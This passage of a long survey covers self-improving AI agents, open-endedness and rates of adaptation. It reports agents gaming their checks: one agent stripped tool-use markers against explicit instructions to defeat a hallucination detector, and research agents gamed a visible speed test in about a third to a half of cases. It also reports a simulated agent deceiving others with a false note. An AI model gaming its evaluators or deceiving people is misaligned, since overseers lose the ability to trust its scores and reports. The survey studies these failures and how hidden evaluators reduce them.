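The researchers tried to use the system to fix this in a new run of 150 rounds, in which agents earned up to 2 points for not inventing tool use. The agents' code added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, and a detector checked the model's own text for those markers, which would show that it had imitated a tool's log. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating, using methods such as removing invented tool use from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, but it had removed the markers against explicit instructions, so the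 detector could not catch imitations. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they saw more cheating when they left it visible.

The main runs may also have leaked test answers. When o1 looked for weaknesses, its prompt included the failed task's official tests, which the agents never saw. Zhang and colleagues checked the edits by hand and found no sign of answers in the agents' code.

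AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, makes cheating less useful by separating two scores. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* to improve an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target. The agent sees one score while it works. The system uses a second score, from data the agent never sees, to decide whether to keep a rewrite of the agent. Every version has the same dollar budget, so none can win by spending more.

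In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the run. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then measured cheating on a different job, writing faster code for graphics processors. They put the code into a real training program to check whether each speed-up on the visible test held up. The original agent gamed the test in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. With only 38 cases, that is a fall from 21 to 12, and nobody knows which rewrites caused it. The fall makes sense, though, because a trick that raises only the visible score doesn't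 help a rewrite survive when a hidden score decides which rewrites are kept.

The final agent also inherited at least one useless trait, a rule meant to guard against lucky scores. When the researchers replayed the runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, but an agent that is good at fixing bugs may be poor at improving itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls this a new evaluation problem, because the best current agent may not produce the strongest descendants.

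The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, picks parents by the record of the whole clade, meaning an agent together with all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the rule. The program adds up the clade's successes and failures on test tasks and draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on them. The agent with the highest number becomes the next parent. The average draw is

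(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

and the draws vary more when the clade has had few tests, which gives new lineages a chance.

Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its three children solve 3 each, while agent B solves 4 and its three children solve 6 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine is 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine counts the results of each agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. A's clade has 15 successes in 40 attempts and B's has 22, so the random scores it draws for them average 0.38 and 0.55, and it will usually choose B. In biological terms, the Huxley-Gödel Machine selects for something close to evolvability, while the older Darwin Gödel Machine selects for the parent's own performance.

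At each step, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either makes a new agent or runs one more test on an existing one, so weak agents don't use up a full round of testing.

### Changing how the edits come about

In both of these systems, an edit starts from a single failure. The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, also lets an agent compare its own attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. If the other agent succeeded, the difference suggests what to fix. The failing agent reads a record of what the other one did and writes its own version, so no code passes between the lineages.

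Comparing failures narrows the search for a fault. Suppose a failed task depends on ten features of an agent's code, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks a feature at random has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If the same fault also caused a second failure, on a task that shares two of those features, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised model. In their simulations, they set the size of the advantage by hand, so the results show how much such an advantage would help but not whether real agents have it. In tests with real agents, the system raised the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%.

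Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot improve the step in which o1 reads the logs and writes a request, because that step is outside their code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole editing procedure inside the agent's code. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does tasks and another edits the whole program, including the editing part.

This made little difference in coding. Under the same settings, hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot set, compared with 14.2% to 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The benefit showed up in other fields. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, hyperagents scored 0.71 on held-out papers and the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero. A version that the researchers had adapted by hand scored 0.59, which was not significantly different, statistically, from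 the hyperagents' score. The zero exaggerates how bad the starting agent was, because it never gave its answer in the required format. Part of the improvement was therefore learning the format.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers tested whether hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics could improve agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the editor fixed to measure only the skill it already had. In 50 attempts, the original editor produced a median gain of zero, whereas the evolved editors produced large gains. Nearly all of the benefit came from the editors, which had acquired generally useful methods, such as keeping a memory and tracking which changes had helped. This is the clearest evidence so far that evolvability can itself improve in such systems.

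*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea to algorithms for optimisation problems. One agent edits itself and a second agent, and the second agent rewrites the algorithm.

### Whether the scores are comparable

The published SWE-bench scores don't establish steady progress, although they rise from 50% for the Darwin Gödel Machine to 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine. The first score comes from a subset of up to 200 tasks and the other two from a set of 60, and the systems used different language models. On Polyglot, the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent scored 50.8% before any editing, well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. A better model accounts for much of the gap. Liu and colleagues also present their result as better than GPT-5's, but their chart mixes a score from 60 Polyglot tasks with scores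 from all 225.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran a fairer comparison. They started every method from the same simple scaffold, allowed each the same number of test runs, tested each on held-out tasks at the end, and repeated each run twelve times. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Polyglot and HumanEval+, a benchmark of programming problems.

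| Method | Polyglot | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| Best of 96 early edits | 60.6% | 85.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 64.0% | 86.5% |
| Predicting an edit's value before running it | 65.2% | 86.6% |

Huxley-Gödel selection gained 6.6 points on Polyglot and 4.2 on HumanEval+. Trying 96 edits, none more than two generations from the starting agent, achieved about half of the Polyglot gain and two-thirds of the HumanEval+ gain. Long lineages helped, but they contributed much less than the full gains. They might have helped more with a more elaborate scaffold that had more parts to change.

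### Checking the systems against the definitions

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, also evolves code, but it does not rewrite its own. Language models write the changes, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. The resulting code is meant for use elsewhere, such as a faster routine for a graphics processor, and plays no part in writing the next routine. Srikanth and colleagues note that people still design most of the search procedure in systems of this kind.

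| System | Heredity | Variation | Reproduction | Competition | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Copy of the parent's code | Parent's edit, after one failure | Parent edits, outside program does the rest | For turns as a parent | Own score, with a bonus for having few children |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Same | Same | Same | For turns as a parent and for tests | Scores of the whole clade |
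| Mendel Gödel Machine | Same | Parent's edit, often after a comparison | Same | For turns as a parent and for tests | Scores of the whole clade |
| Hyperagents | Same, including the editing procedure | Parent's edit, possibly to its own editor | Same | For turns as a parent | Own score, with a bonus for having few children |
| AIDE² | Copy of the best agent's code | Edit by a separate agent | Separate agent and outside program | Against the current best | Hidden score |
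| AlphaEvolve | Only in the programs it makes | Edits by language models | Only of programs | Only among programs | Score on the task |

The first four systems meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution. Their heredity is partly Lamarckian, because a parent's experience on the tests shapes the edit that its child inherits. Agents are never removed from the archive, but they compete for a limited number of turns as a parent. AIDE² is a marginal case. Only the current best agent has successors, as in the simplest evolutionary algorithms. In AIDE²'s main run, the engineers' agent made every edit, so the evolving agent never edited itself.

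None of the six agents changes a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could one day rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this out because training is expensive. The agents also don't find their own computers, so their reproduction depends on machinery that people provide.

### Who sets the tests?

Boudry rejects the idea that the Darwin Gödel Machine is close to an ecosystem. People chose its benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. No agent reproduces outside the experiment. He compares the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria under antibiotics, an analogy he credits to Claude.

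Selecting among agents that rewrite their own code is a breeder scenario, like breeding corn. Corn with a higher yield is no better at breeding corn, but Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that gets better at the coding benchmark also gets better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. If they are right, selection for coding skill is also selection for evolvability, and progress could speed up.

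Their own run provides some support. When improved agents did the editing, 41 of the 80 children could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the first agent made every edit. The link is weaker outside coding. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which wouldn't help it edit its own code. In the transfer experiment, agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine were of little use as editors in a new field.

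Srikanth and colleagues tested the claim directly for research agents in what they call an ignition test. The best agent from the first half of their run took over the rewriting in three new runs, and the engineers' agent did it in three others. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. Six runs are too few to show which agent was the better editor. The evolved agent reached its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but that could also be chance.

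Boudry's argument is about who decides what counts as improvement, so Zhang and colleagues could be right about how fast the agents improve without refuting him. Agent 114 is a bigger problem for him because it got top marks by doing what the test's designers had forbidden.

Some researchers are also giving up some control over the benchmarks that decide which agents reproduce. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The criterion can change between stages of a run but stays fixed within each stage. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the work as preliminary and says that longer runs are needed to see how far it can go. This too is breeding, because people still design the process that changes the evaluators and can stop it at any time.

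## Open-endedness: definitions, tests and results

A process is open-ended, roughly, if it keeps producing new things. Biological evolution is the standard example, since it has produced new kinds of organism for more than three billion years. The Darwin Gödel Machine would presumably run out of improvements much sooner, because an agent that solved every task in its benchmark could not score any higher. Researchers disagree about a more exact definition, and the choice affects whether a model trained on fixed data could ever be open-ended.

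### Kinds of novelty

The word "end" can mean a stopping point or a goal. A planet can circle its star indefinitely without doing anything new, and a throw of the dice has no goal but is over in a second. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) think the most useful sense of "open-ended" combines the two, so that the process neither stops nor has a specific objective. They also reviewed earlier definitions, most of which required continual novelty or continually growing complexity. They considered novelty necessary but not sufficient, because some of it is trivial, and growing complexity sufficient but not necessary.

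Taylor's *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems* describes "ongoing adaptive novelty" as one of the most widely accepted hallmarks of open-ended evolution in artificial-life research. The word "adaptive" excludes new forms that don't benefit the individuals that have them. Taylor divides novelty into three kinds, according to how much an observer's description of the system has to change. Banzhaf and colleagues had already drawn the same distinctions under different names.

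| Taylor's term | Banzhaf and colleagues' term | Change to the description | Biological example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Variation | New values for existing features | A different number of vertebrae |
| Expansive | Innovation | A new item of a familiar kind | A new species in an existing genus |
| Transformational | Emergence | A new concept | The first winged flight |

A coding agent that makes five attempts at each task instead of three would show exploratory novelty, and one with a new editing tool would arguably show expansive novelty.

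Banzhaf and colleagues do not count endless variation as open-endedness, but Taylor does, because a space of fixed size can still be too large for evolution to exhaust. For example, a genome of 1,000 letters, with four possible letters at each position, has about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences. The two sides disagree about whether a limit matters if no real process would ever reach it.

Taylor also explains why evolution can stop. If individuals don't affect one another and the test of fitness never changes, a population eventually reaches a point where no available mutation helps. Evolving new ways to mutate may let it improve further, but it will still stop once every individual has the highest possible fitness. To keep exploring, the population needs a test that keeps changing. Organisms can change the test by altering their surroundings or competing with one another.

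Even this produces only exploratory novelty. Larger kinds of novelty depend on what organisms and their world are made of. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before any of them flew. Most simulated worlds have few components that, like feathers, have more than one useful property.

Stepney and Beslon (2016) conclude in *Open-Endedness* that ordinary simulations can produce real novelty but probably can't do so continually, because their fixed code cannot directly exploit what has emerged. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, and patterns called gliders travel across the grid. An observer needs the concept of a glider to describe what is happening, but the code represents only cells. Agents that rewrite their own code are less restricted, since a new tool becomes part of the program that later agents run.

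### A definition based on prediction

Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more general definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. It doesn't mention evolution. A system produces a series of things, such as designs or scientific papers, and an observer tries to predict them. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended to that observer if it meets two conditions:

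- *Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- *Learnability:* for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

There is always a later product that is harder to predict, but seeing more of the series makes any given future product easier to predict.

Random noise fails the novelty condition. Suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. An observer who starts by giving every face a probability of 1/6 has an expected loss of 1.79, using the same logarithmic loss as a language model. As the observer learns the true odds, the loss falls towards 1.50. But at any moment the expected loss is the same for the next throw as for the millionth, so later throws are no harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues make this point with a television showing static. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary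 new channels, the series is novel but not learnable, because the observer can't use earlier channels to predict later ones.

If a model that has finished training answers the same prompt repeatedly, each answer comes from the same probability distribution. The model will occasionally write something very unlikely, but the definition uses the expected error, so the series of answers still fails the novelty condition.

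A growing body of science can meet both conditions. Hughes and colleagues imagine a research student who tries to predict a laboratory's papers. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher numbers mean worse predictions.

| What the student has read | Electromagnetism | Quantum mechanics | Particle physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newtonian mechanics | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Electromagnetism as well | – | 4 | 7 |
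| Quantum mechanics as well | – | – | 4 |

The errors grow from left to right, which indicates novelty, and shrink from top to bottom, which indicates learnability. A finite table cannot show that these trends continue forever, so the definition also allows a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. Experiments can only test for this weaker property.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A new aircraft design may be novel to a mouse, but the mouse can't learn from it, while an alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace may understand it at once and find nothing new. The learnability condition is very strict, because a single misleading paper that made later ones harder to predict would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that allows occasional exceptions.

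### Can a model trained on fixed data be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue that current models are not open-ended to any observer who can model their training data. The data are fixed, and they must be learnable because the model learned them. An observer who keeps watching will eventually learn them too, and after that the model's output will contain nothing new to that observer.

The data are not fixed in reinforcement learning or across a series of retrained models, but the argument still applies to any model once it is frozen, however it was trained, because its probabilities for a given prompt no longer change. The argument also doesn't require the model to have learned its data perfectly, since the observer only has to predict the model.

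The restriction to observers who can model the training data is more important, because no person can do so. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model may look open-ended to people, whose memories are limited. They compare this to reading Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty, where a reader would keep finding learnable surprises until they began to forget the earlier articles. They expected such a model to fail to find new and correct solutions in narrower tasks, such as planning. The 2026 results in mathematics count against that expectation. But even hundreds of new results don't show that a frozen model could keep producing them indefinitely.

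The main gap in the argument is that it assumes the prompt never changes. A different prompt gives different probabilities, so a model whose prompts depend on its earlier work is no longer like a die. Hughes and colleagues concede that this "breaks the logic" of their argument, and suggest that a model could keep recombining ideas if something outside it checked which ones were valid. Their early example of such a loop is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its language model, whose weights never change, sets the tasks and revises programs in response to feedback. The agent saves working programs in a library for later use.

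Memory partly determines whether such a loop could run forever without settling down. With a fixed-size memory and no outside input, the loop has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually settle into a repeating pattern of outputs or probabilities. The number of states may be so large that this makes no practical difference. A memory that can grow without limit, or contact with the outside world, removes this theoretical restriction. There are also proofs that a language model with unlimited storage can simulate any computer if it follows its encoded rules exactly, which real models don't always do.

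Frozen weights therefore do not rule out open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that probably no one can collect in advance, at reasonable cost, a dataset that teaches a model to be open-ended. They point out that records of how ideas develop are rarely complete, and that staying novel requires continual adjustment to what the observer has already seen. This claim is more plausible than the impossibility argument, but it takes experiments to find out how well a frozen model does inside a loop.

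### Early systems: POET and XLand

POET, introduced in 2019, trains a population of agents, each paired with its own environment. The algorithm mutates the environments and looks for ones that are challenging and that some agents handle much better than others. It also occasionally moves agents between environments. This let some agents build on skills learned in other environments to solve terrains that direct training could not. But a fixed set of parameters describes every terrain, so POET has to level off once its agents can solve all of them.

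XLand, which DeepMind developed between 2021 and 2023, is a three-dimensional world of games. Its second version has 25 billion task variations, and training favours those from which the agent, AdA, can learn most at that point. AdA gradually learned to handle a wider range of unfamiliar tasks, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA open-ended only for about a month. Making the agent larger and adding tasks both widened what it could do, which suggests that the plateau came from the size of the world and the network.

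### Bacteria as a standard of comparison

Richard Lenski, who also led the Avida study, began the best-known experiment on long-term evolution in 1988. It has 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask with the same small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive ancestors and make them compete with their descendants.

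The conditions stay the same, so Taylor's argument suggests that the bacteria should reach an optimum and stop improving. After 50,000 generations, they were still improving and grew about 70% faster than their ancestor in direct competition. The gains had slowed, but Lenski and colleagues found that a curve with no upper limit predicted them better than a curve with one. An optimum may still exist, but be too far away to stop the improvement in practice.

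Steadily rising fitness isn't very novel by Hughes and colleagues' definition, because a simple formula predicts it. The more surprising change came around generation 31,500, when one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks from the start but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. When the researchers revived older samples of that population and let them evolve again, the later samples were more likely to repeat the change. Earlier mutations had apparently made the change easier to evolve.

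This took about 15 years, and only one of the 12 populations did it. An experiment with AI agents that lasts a few thousand steps could easily end before anything comparable happened. A burst of novelty early in a run is also weak evidence that it will continue, as AdA's plateau showed.

### Language-model agents that leave notes

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world in which agents live, reproduce and die. A frozen, open language model derived from DeepSeek-R1 makes all their decisions. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Agents need food for energy, live for at most 100 steps and see only nearby squares. They can move, talk, give or steal energy, and spend energy to produce a child that inherits their personality scores with small random changes.

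They can also leave written notes, which later agents can read, edit, carry or destroy. The notes let knowledge outlast the agents that discovered it. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for collaboration, then to rules for sharing energy, and then to a master plan that included information from other agents' food maps. One agent used a note to deceive others. It warned that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped to keep them away.

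The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. The table gives averages for four of them.

| Version | Steps before the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Prompt urges creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents prompted to be creative wrote many notes but neglected to eat or reproduce, and soon died out. Agents with plentiful food and longer memories also did badly. Longer memory shortened the runs when food was scarce too, so the extra text may have impaired the model's decisions.

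Claude models, which had no influence on the world, rated each note's novelty from 0 to 5 and identified the earlier notes it drew on. Most notes scored zero. In the standard version, about 0.2% scored above 4.2, compared with about 1% when food was plentiful. Yet the standard version had the longest lines of descent, in which each note built on an earlier one. Its longest line averaged 175 notes, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. *TerraLingua* argues that open-endedness requires persistence, lineage and complexity as well as novelty, and concludes that the world supports open-ended cultural evolution when all four are considered together.

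The results show that agents with frozen weights can build on one another's work over many generations, but these results are weaker evidence of open-endedness. The standard runs lasted four times as long as those with plentiful food, so they had more time to produce long lines of descent. Since most notes contained nothing new, many links in those lines may have been minor edits. A total for a whole run also doesn't show whether valuable new ideas were still appearing at the end.

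### Breeding pictures with vision-language models

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. A small neural network generated each picture by calculating the colour at every point. Users picked the pictures they liked, then picked again from the mutated offspring the site produced. They could publish the results for other users to start from. Nobody set a goal, and some of the best pictures came from ancestors that looked nothing like them. In one line of descent, a face led to an eye, then a frog, then a car.

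Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced the people with models that process both images and text. In each session, a model starts either from random pictures or from one it chooses out of 100 sampled from the shared archive. It then selects parents from a population of 15 pictures in each of 20 generations and publishes one result. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,000 sessions per run and six runs per setting.

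The researchers compared the archives with the human one on three measures, for which higher scores are better. Recall measures how closely the pictures came to depicting 1,824 common objects, and the other two measure how varied the pictures and their captions were.

| Who chose | Recall | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
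| Gemini, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, ten earlier steps in context | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Gemini, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

In the standard setting, the model could see one earlier step. It produced more recognisable pictures than random choice did, but hardly any more variety. It kept returning to the same forms and published dozens of near-copies of them. Its line of descent to a car took smaller steps than the human one, passing through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. More memory didn't necessarily help. When the model could see ten earlier steps, several runs filled up with almost photographic pictures of soda cans from above.

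Some random choices made the archives more varied, but too many made the pictures less recognisable. Giving each session one of 1,000 short personality descriptions worked best, raising the variety of captions to the human level. Earle and colleagues suggest that a model with unusual tastes then had to start from pictures that others had made for different reasons. But 10% to 20% of these archives consisted of busy, mostly grey patterns that meant nothing to a person, though the captioning model apparently described them in many different ways.

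This is a practical example of the problem of the television showing static. A measure of variety can reward noise, and an automatic observer can detect differences that mean nothing to people. The researchers still found the human archive more striking than the scores suggest, although they had no independent judges. A stronger model doesn't seem to be enough either, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and focused more narrowly on perfecting particular forms.

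The experiment shows that replacing people with capable models can preserve the procedure but lose much of the diversity that made it work. It doesn't show that models are incapable of open-ended discovery, because it tested only one kind of picture, and Earle and colleagues think that most of their settings deserve longer runs.

### What computability theory proves

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) presents a theoretical result that might seem to limit self-improving agents. It considers yes-or-no questions about whole numbers, such as whether a number is prime. Let A be an outside source of answers that the agent can consult, such as a database or a model. A question belongs to the set C(A) if some program could answer it correctly for every number, given access to A and as much time and memory as it needs.

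Lu proves that an agent can't leave C(A) by rewriting itself, provided that a program with access to A could carry out every revision. The proof treats the agent's code, evaluator and method of improvement as data. A single program can then simulate the agent's whole history, including every rewrite, and give the same final answer. The proof covers evaluators with a fixed specification that a program can run, and also evaluators that the agent rewrites, because only A has to stay fixed. If the agent also gets answers from another source, such as a human teacher, the limit becomes what a program could answer using both A and that source. A finite file of training data doesn't raise the limit, because a programmer could have put the file into the program at the start.

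In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents' code and the archive can change, while the frozen language model, the code repositories and the feedback from tests belong to A. Under these assumptions, no series of edits would produce an agent that could decide, for every program with access to A, whether that program will eventually stop. This is a version of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no ordinary program can solve.

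This limit has little bearing on practical progress. In principle, an ordinary computer with unlimited memory can already run every program that such an agent could become. The theorem doesn't limit how many useful programs an agent finds, how fast they run or how soon it finds them. Lu's example is an agent that keeps adding answers to a table, so that it can answer more and more questions quickly while staying within C(A). The theorem also doesn't rule out open-endedness, because a program could go on proving longer and harder theorems forever within the same class. It assumes exact answers to every question, so approximate or random answers need a separate analysis.

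Lu's other results concern when an agent can safely stop consulting a teacher. Suppose the teacher adds up some of a number's last three binary digits and reports 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. The agent knows this, but not which digits the teacher uses. The teacher reports 0 for the number 3, 1 for 5 and 1 for 6. Two rules fit all three answers, one using the last two digits and the other using only the third from the end, but they give different answers for the number 1. Asking about 1 instead of 6 would have shown which rule was right. In this example, it is easy to work out which questions are enough to identify the rule. Lu proves that no general method can do this for arbitrary programs.

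A related theorem is more relevant to evaluators. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. If such a test existed, someone could write a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Either verdict would be wrong. Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the test is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

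A test can still avoid all false approvals if it is allowed to reject some real improvements. Moser and colleagues also show that a search can find every improvement among a finite number of proposals if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed time. The guarantee applies only to that score, and they construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. Their theorem shows that a program that defeats the test always exists, but not that an agent is likely to find it. Hiding the test may make such a program harder to find, as it seemed to in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

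### Evolvable without being open-ended, and the reverse

A population can remain evolvable indefinitely without being open-ended. Suppose a genetic algorithm breeds eight-bit strings, and the target switches between all ones and all zeros every hundred generations. After each switch, mutation produces better strings and selection spreads them, so the population never loses its ability to adapt. But there are only 256 possible strings, and anyone who watches a few cycles can predict what will happen next.

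AlphaGo, an earlier relative of AlphaZero that plays only Go, is an example of the reverse. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended to expert human players because it kept finding strategies that surprised them and that they could learn from. But like AlphaZero, it was trained through self-play, not evolution. Go has a finite number of positions, so AlphaGo couldn't keep finding new strategies forever, and an observer who already knew perfect play would never have found its strategies novel.

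The difference matters for the risks Müller and colleagues describe. A self-copying program that evolved one very effective way of spreading, and then nothing else, would not be open-ended, but it could still do a great deal of damage.

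## How fast learning and evolution adapt, and towards what

The time people would have to contain such a program depends partly on how fast it could adapt. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao compared three ways a population can recover after its environment changes. In the first, only selection acts. In the second, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned (Lamarckian inheritance). In the third, agent-directed evolution, individuals also make variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

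### Growth regret

In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual chooses action A or B, and only those that choose the right action for their generation reproduce. Let p be the probability that A is right, and f the share of a lineage's members that choose A.

The best value of f is p. If A is right 80% of the time, a lineage that always chooses A dies out the first time B is right. A lineage in which 80% choose A and 20% choose B has survivors in every generation and grows fastest in the long run.

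Growth regret is the average growth that a lineage loses in each generation by behaving differently from this optimum:

growth regret = p × log(p/f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The logarithms are natural. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Regret is zero when f equals p. When f is close to p, halving the gap between them cuts regret to about a quarter.

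Suppose A used to be right half the time and is now right 80% of the time. A lineage that still chooses A half the time has a growth regret, which Lo and Zhao call Δ, of 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193. So a lineage with the new best behaviour typically grows about 21% more per generation than one with the old behaviour.

### Three rates of adaptation

The population starts as a mixture of two lineages, one with the new best behaviour and one with the old behaviour. In the long run, the population's growth regret shrinks by a roughly constant percentage each generation, to about e^(−r) times its previous value, where r is the adaptation rate.

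*With selection alone*, regret eventually falls at a rate of 2Δ. Neither lineage changes its behaviour, but the old lineage's share of the population eventually shrinks at a rate of Δ. Regret falls at twice that rate because it depends on the square of the remaining gap.

*With inherited learning*, the rate is −2 log(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that the old lineage closes each generation. If λ is 0.2, the gap between its behaviour and the best one shrinks from 0.3 to 0.24, then to 0.192.

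*With agent-directed evolution*, each agent makes n variants of itself, and each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, between zero and a maximum ρ. An evaluator picks the variant closest to the best behaviour, and that variant then learns as before. The rate is −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G, where G is the average gain from the best of the n variants. On the easiest problems, where ρ is 1 and a single variant could close almost the whole gap, G is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 25/12, or about 2.08, for four variants.

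| Process | Long-run rate | Generations to cut regret to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.385 | 12 |
| Selection and inherited learning, λ = 0.2 | 0.446 | 10 |
| The same, plus four variants on the easiest problem | 4.6 | 1 |

The values in the last column are log(100), about 4.6, divided by each rate, and are only a rough guide over so few generations. If almost nobody has the new best behaviour at the start, an exact calculation gives 12 generations for learning instead of 10. The agents with four variants would have a 36% chance of reaching 1% in the first generation.

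Each extra variant adds less than the one before. On the easiest problem, the fifth variant adds 1/5 to G and the hundredth adds 1/100. On a harder problem, where ρ is 0.5, four variants add about 1.0 to the rate instead of 4.2, and no number of variants could add more than 1.4.

Lo and Zhao also calculate how many variants an agent should make to adapt using the fewest resources. If each variant takes 5% as many resources as a generation of learning and λ is 0.1, the best number is nine when ρ is 1, five when ρ is 0.5, three when ρ is 0.2 and zero when ρ is 0.005. An agent that minimizes its use of resources would therefore search less on harder problems, because each attempt achieves less.

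### Rare variants and slow learners

The long-run rates leave out a delay that affects only selection. If the lineage with the best behaviour starts as a tiny share q of the population, it first needs about log(1/q)/Δ generations to become common. In the example, a lineage that starts as one individual in 10,000 needs about 48 generations, four times the 12 in the table. If no individual has the best behaviour at the start, selection alone cannot produce it.

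Lo and Zhao simulated a smaller change, from 40% to 60%, with the fit lineage again starting at one in 10,000. They set λ to 0.1 and ρ to 0.5. Cutting regret to 1% took an average of 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with inherited learning and 6.2 with one variant per generation. At its long-run rate, selection would have taken only 28 generations, so most of the 145 came from the delay.

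Learning can be slower than selection. In the 50%-to-80% example with λ at 0.1, the long-run rate is 0.211 with learning and 0.385 with selection alone. Learning is faster only when λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.175 in this example.

Adding learning to selection can lower the rate, because as the old lineage learns, its behaviour gets closer to that of the fit lineage and selection has less difference to act on. The combined rate is therefore not the sum of the two, and in the long run only the learning rate matters. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (2021) had already looked for conditions under which learning from ancestors' experience speeds up natural selection.

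In practice, even a slow learner may do better than selection if the fit lineage is rare. If that lineage starts at one in 10,000, a population with λ at 0.1 would reach 1% of its initial regret in about 22 generations, while selection alone would take about 60. Selection would overtake the learning population only after about 105 generations, when regret in both cases would be less than a billionth of its starting value.

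### Adapting to the wrong target

So far, the evaluator's target has been the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao next suppose that this target is wrong. Agents search and learn towards it, while the real environment still determines which agents reproduce.

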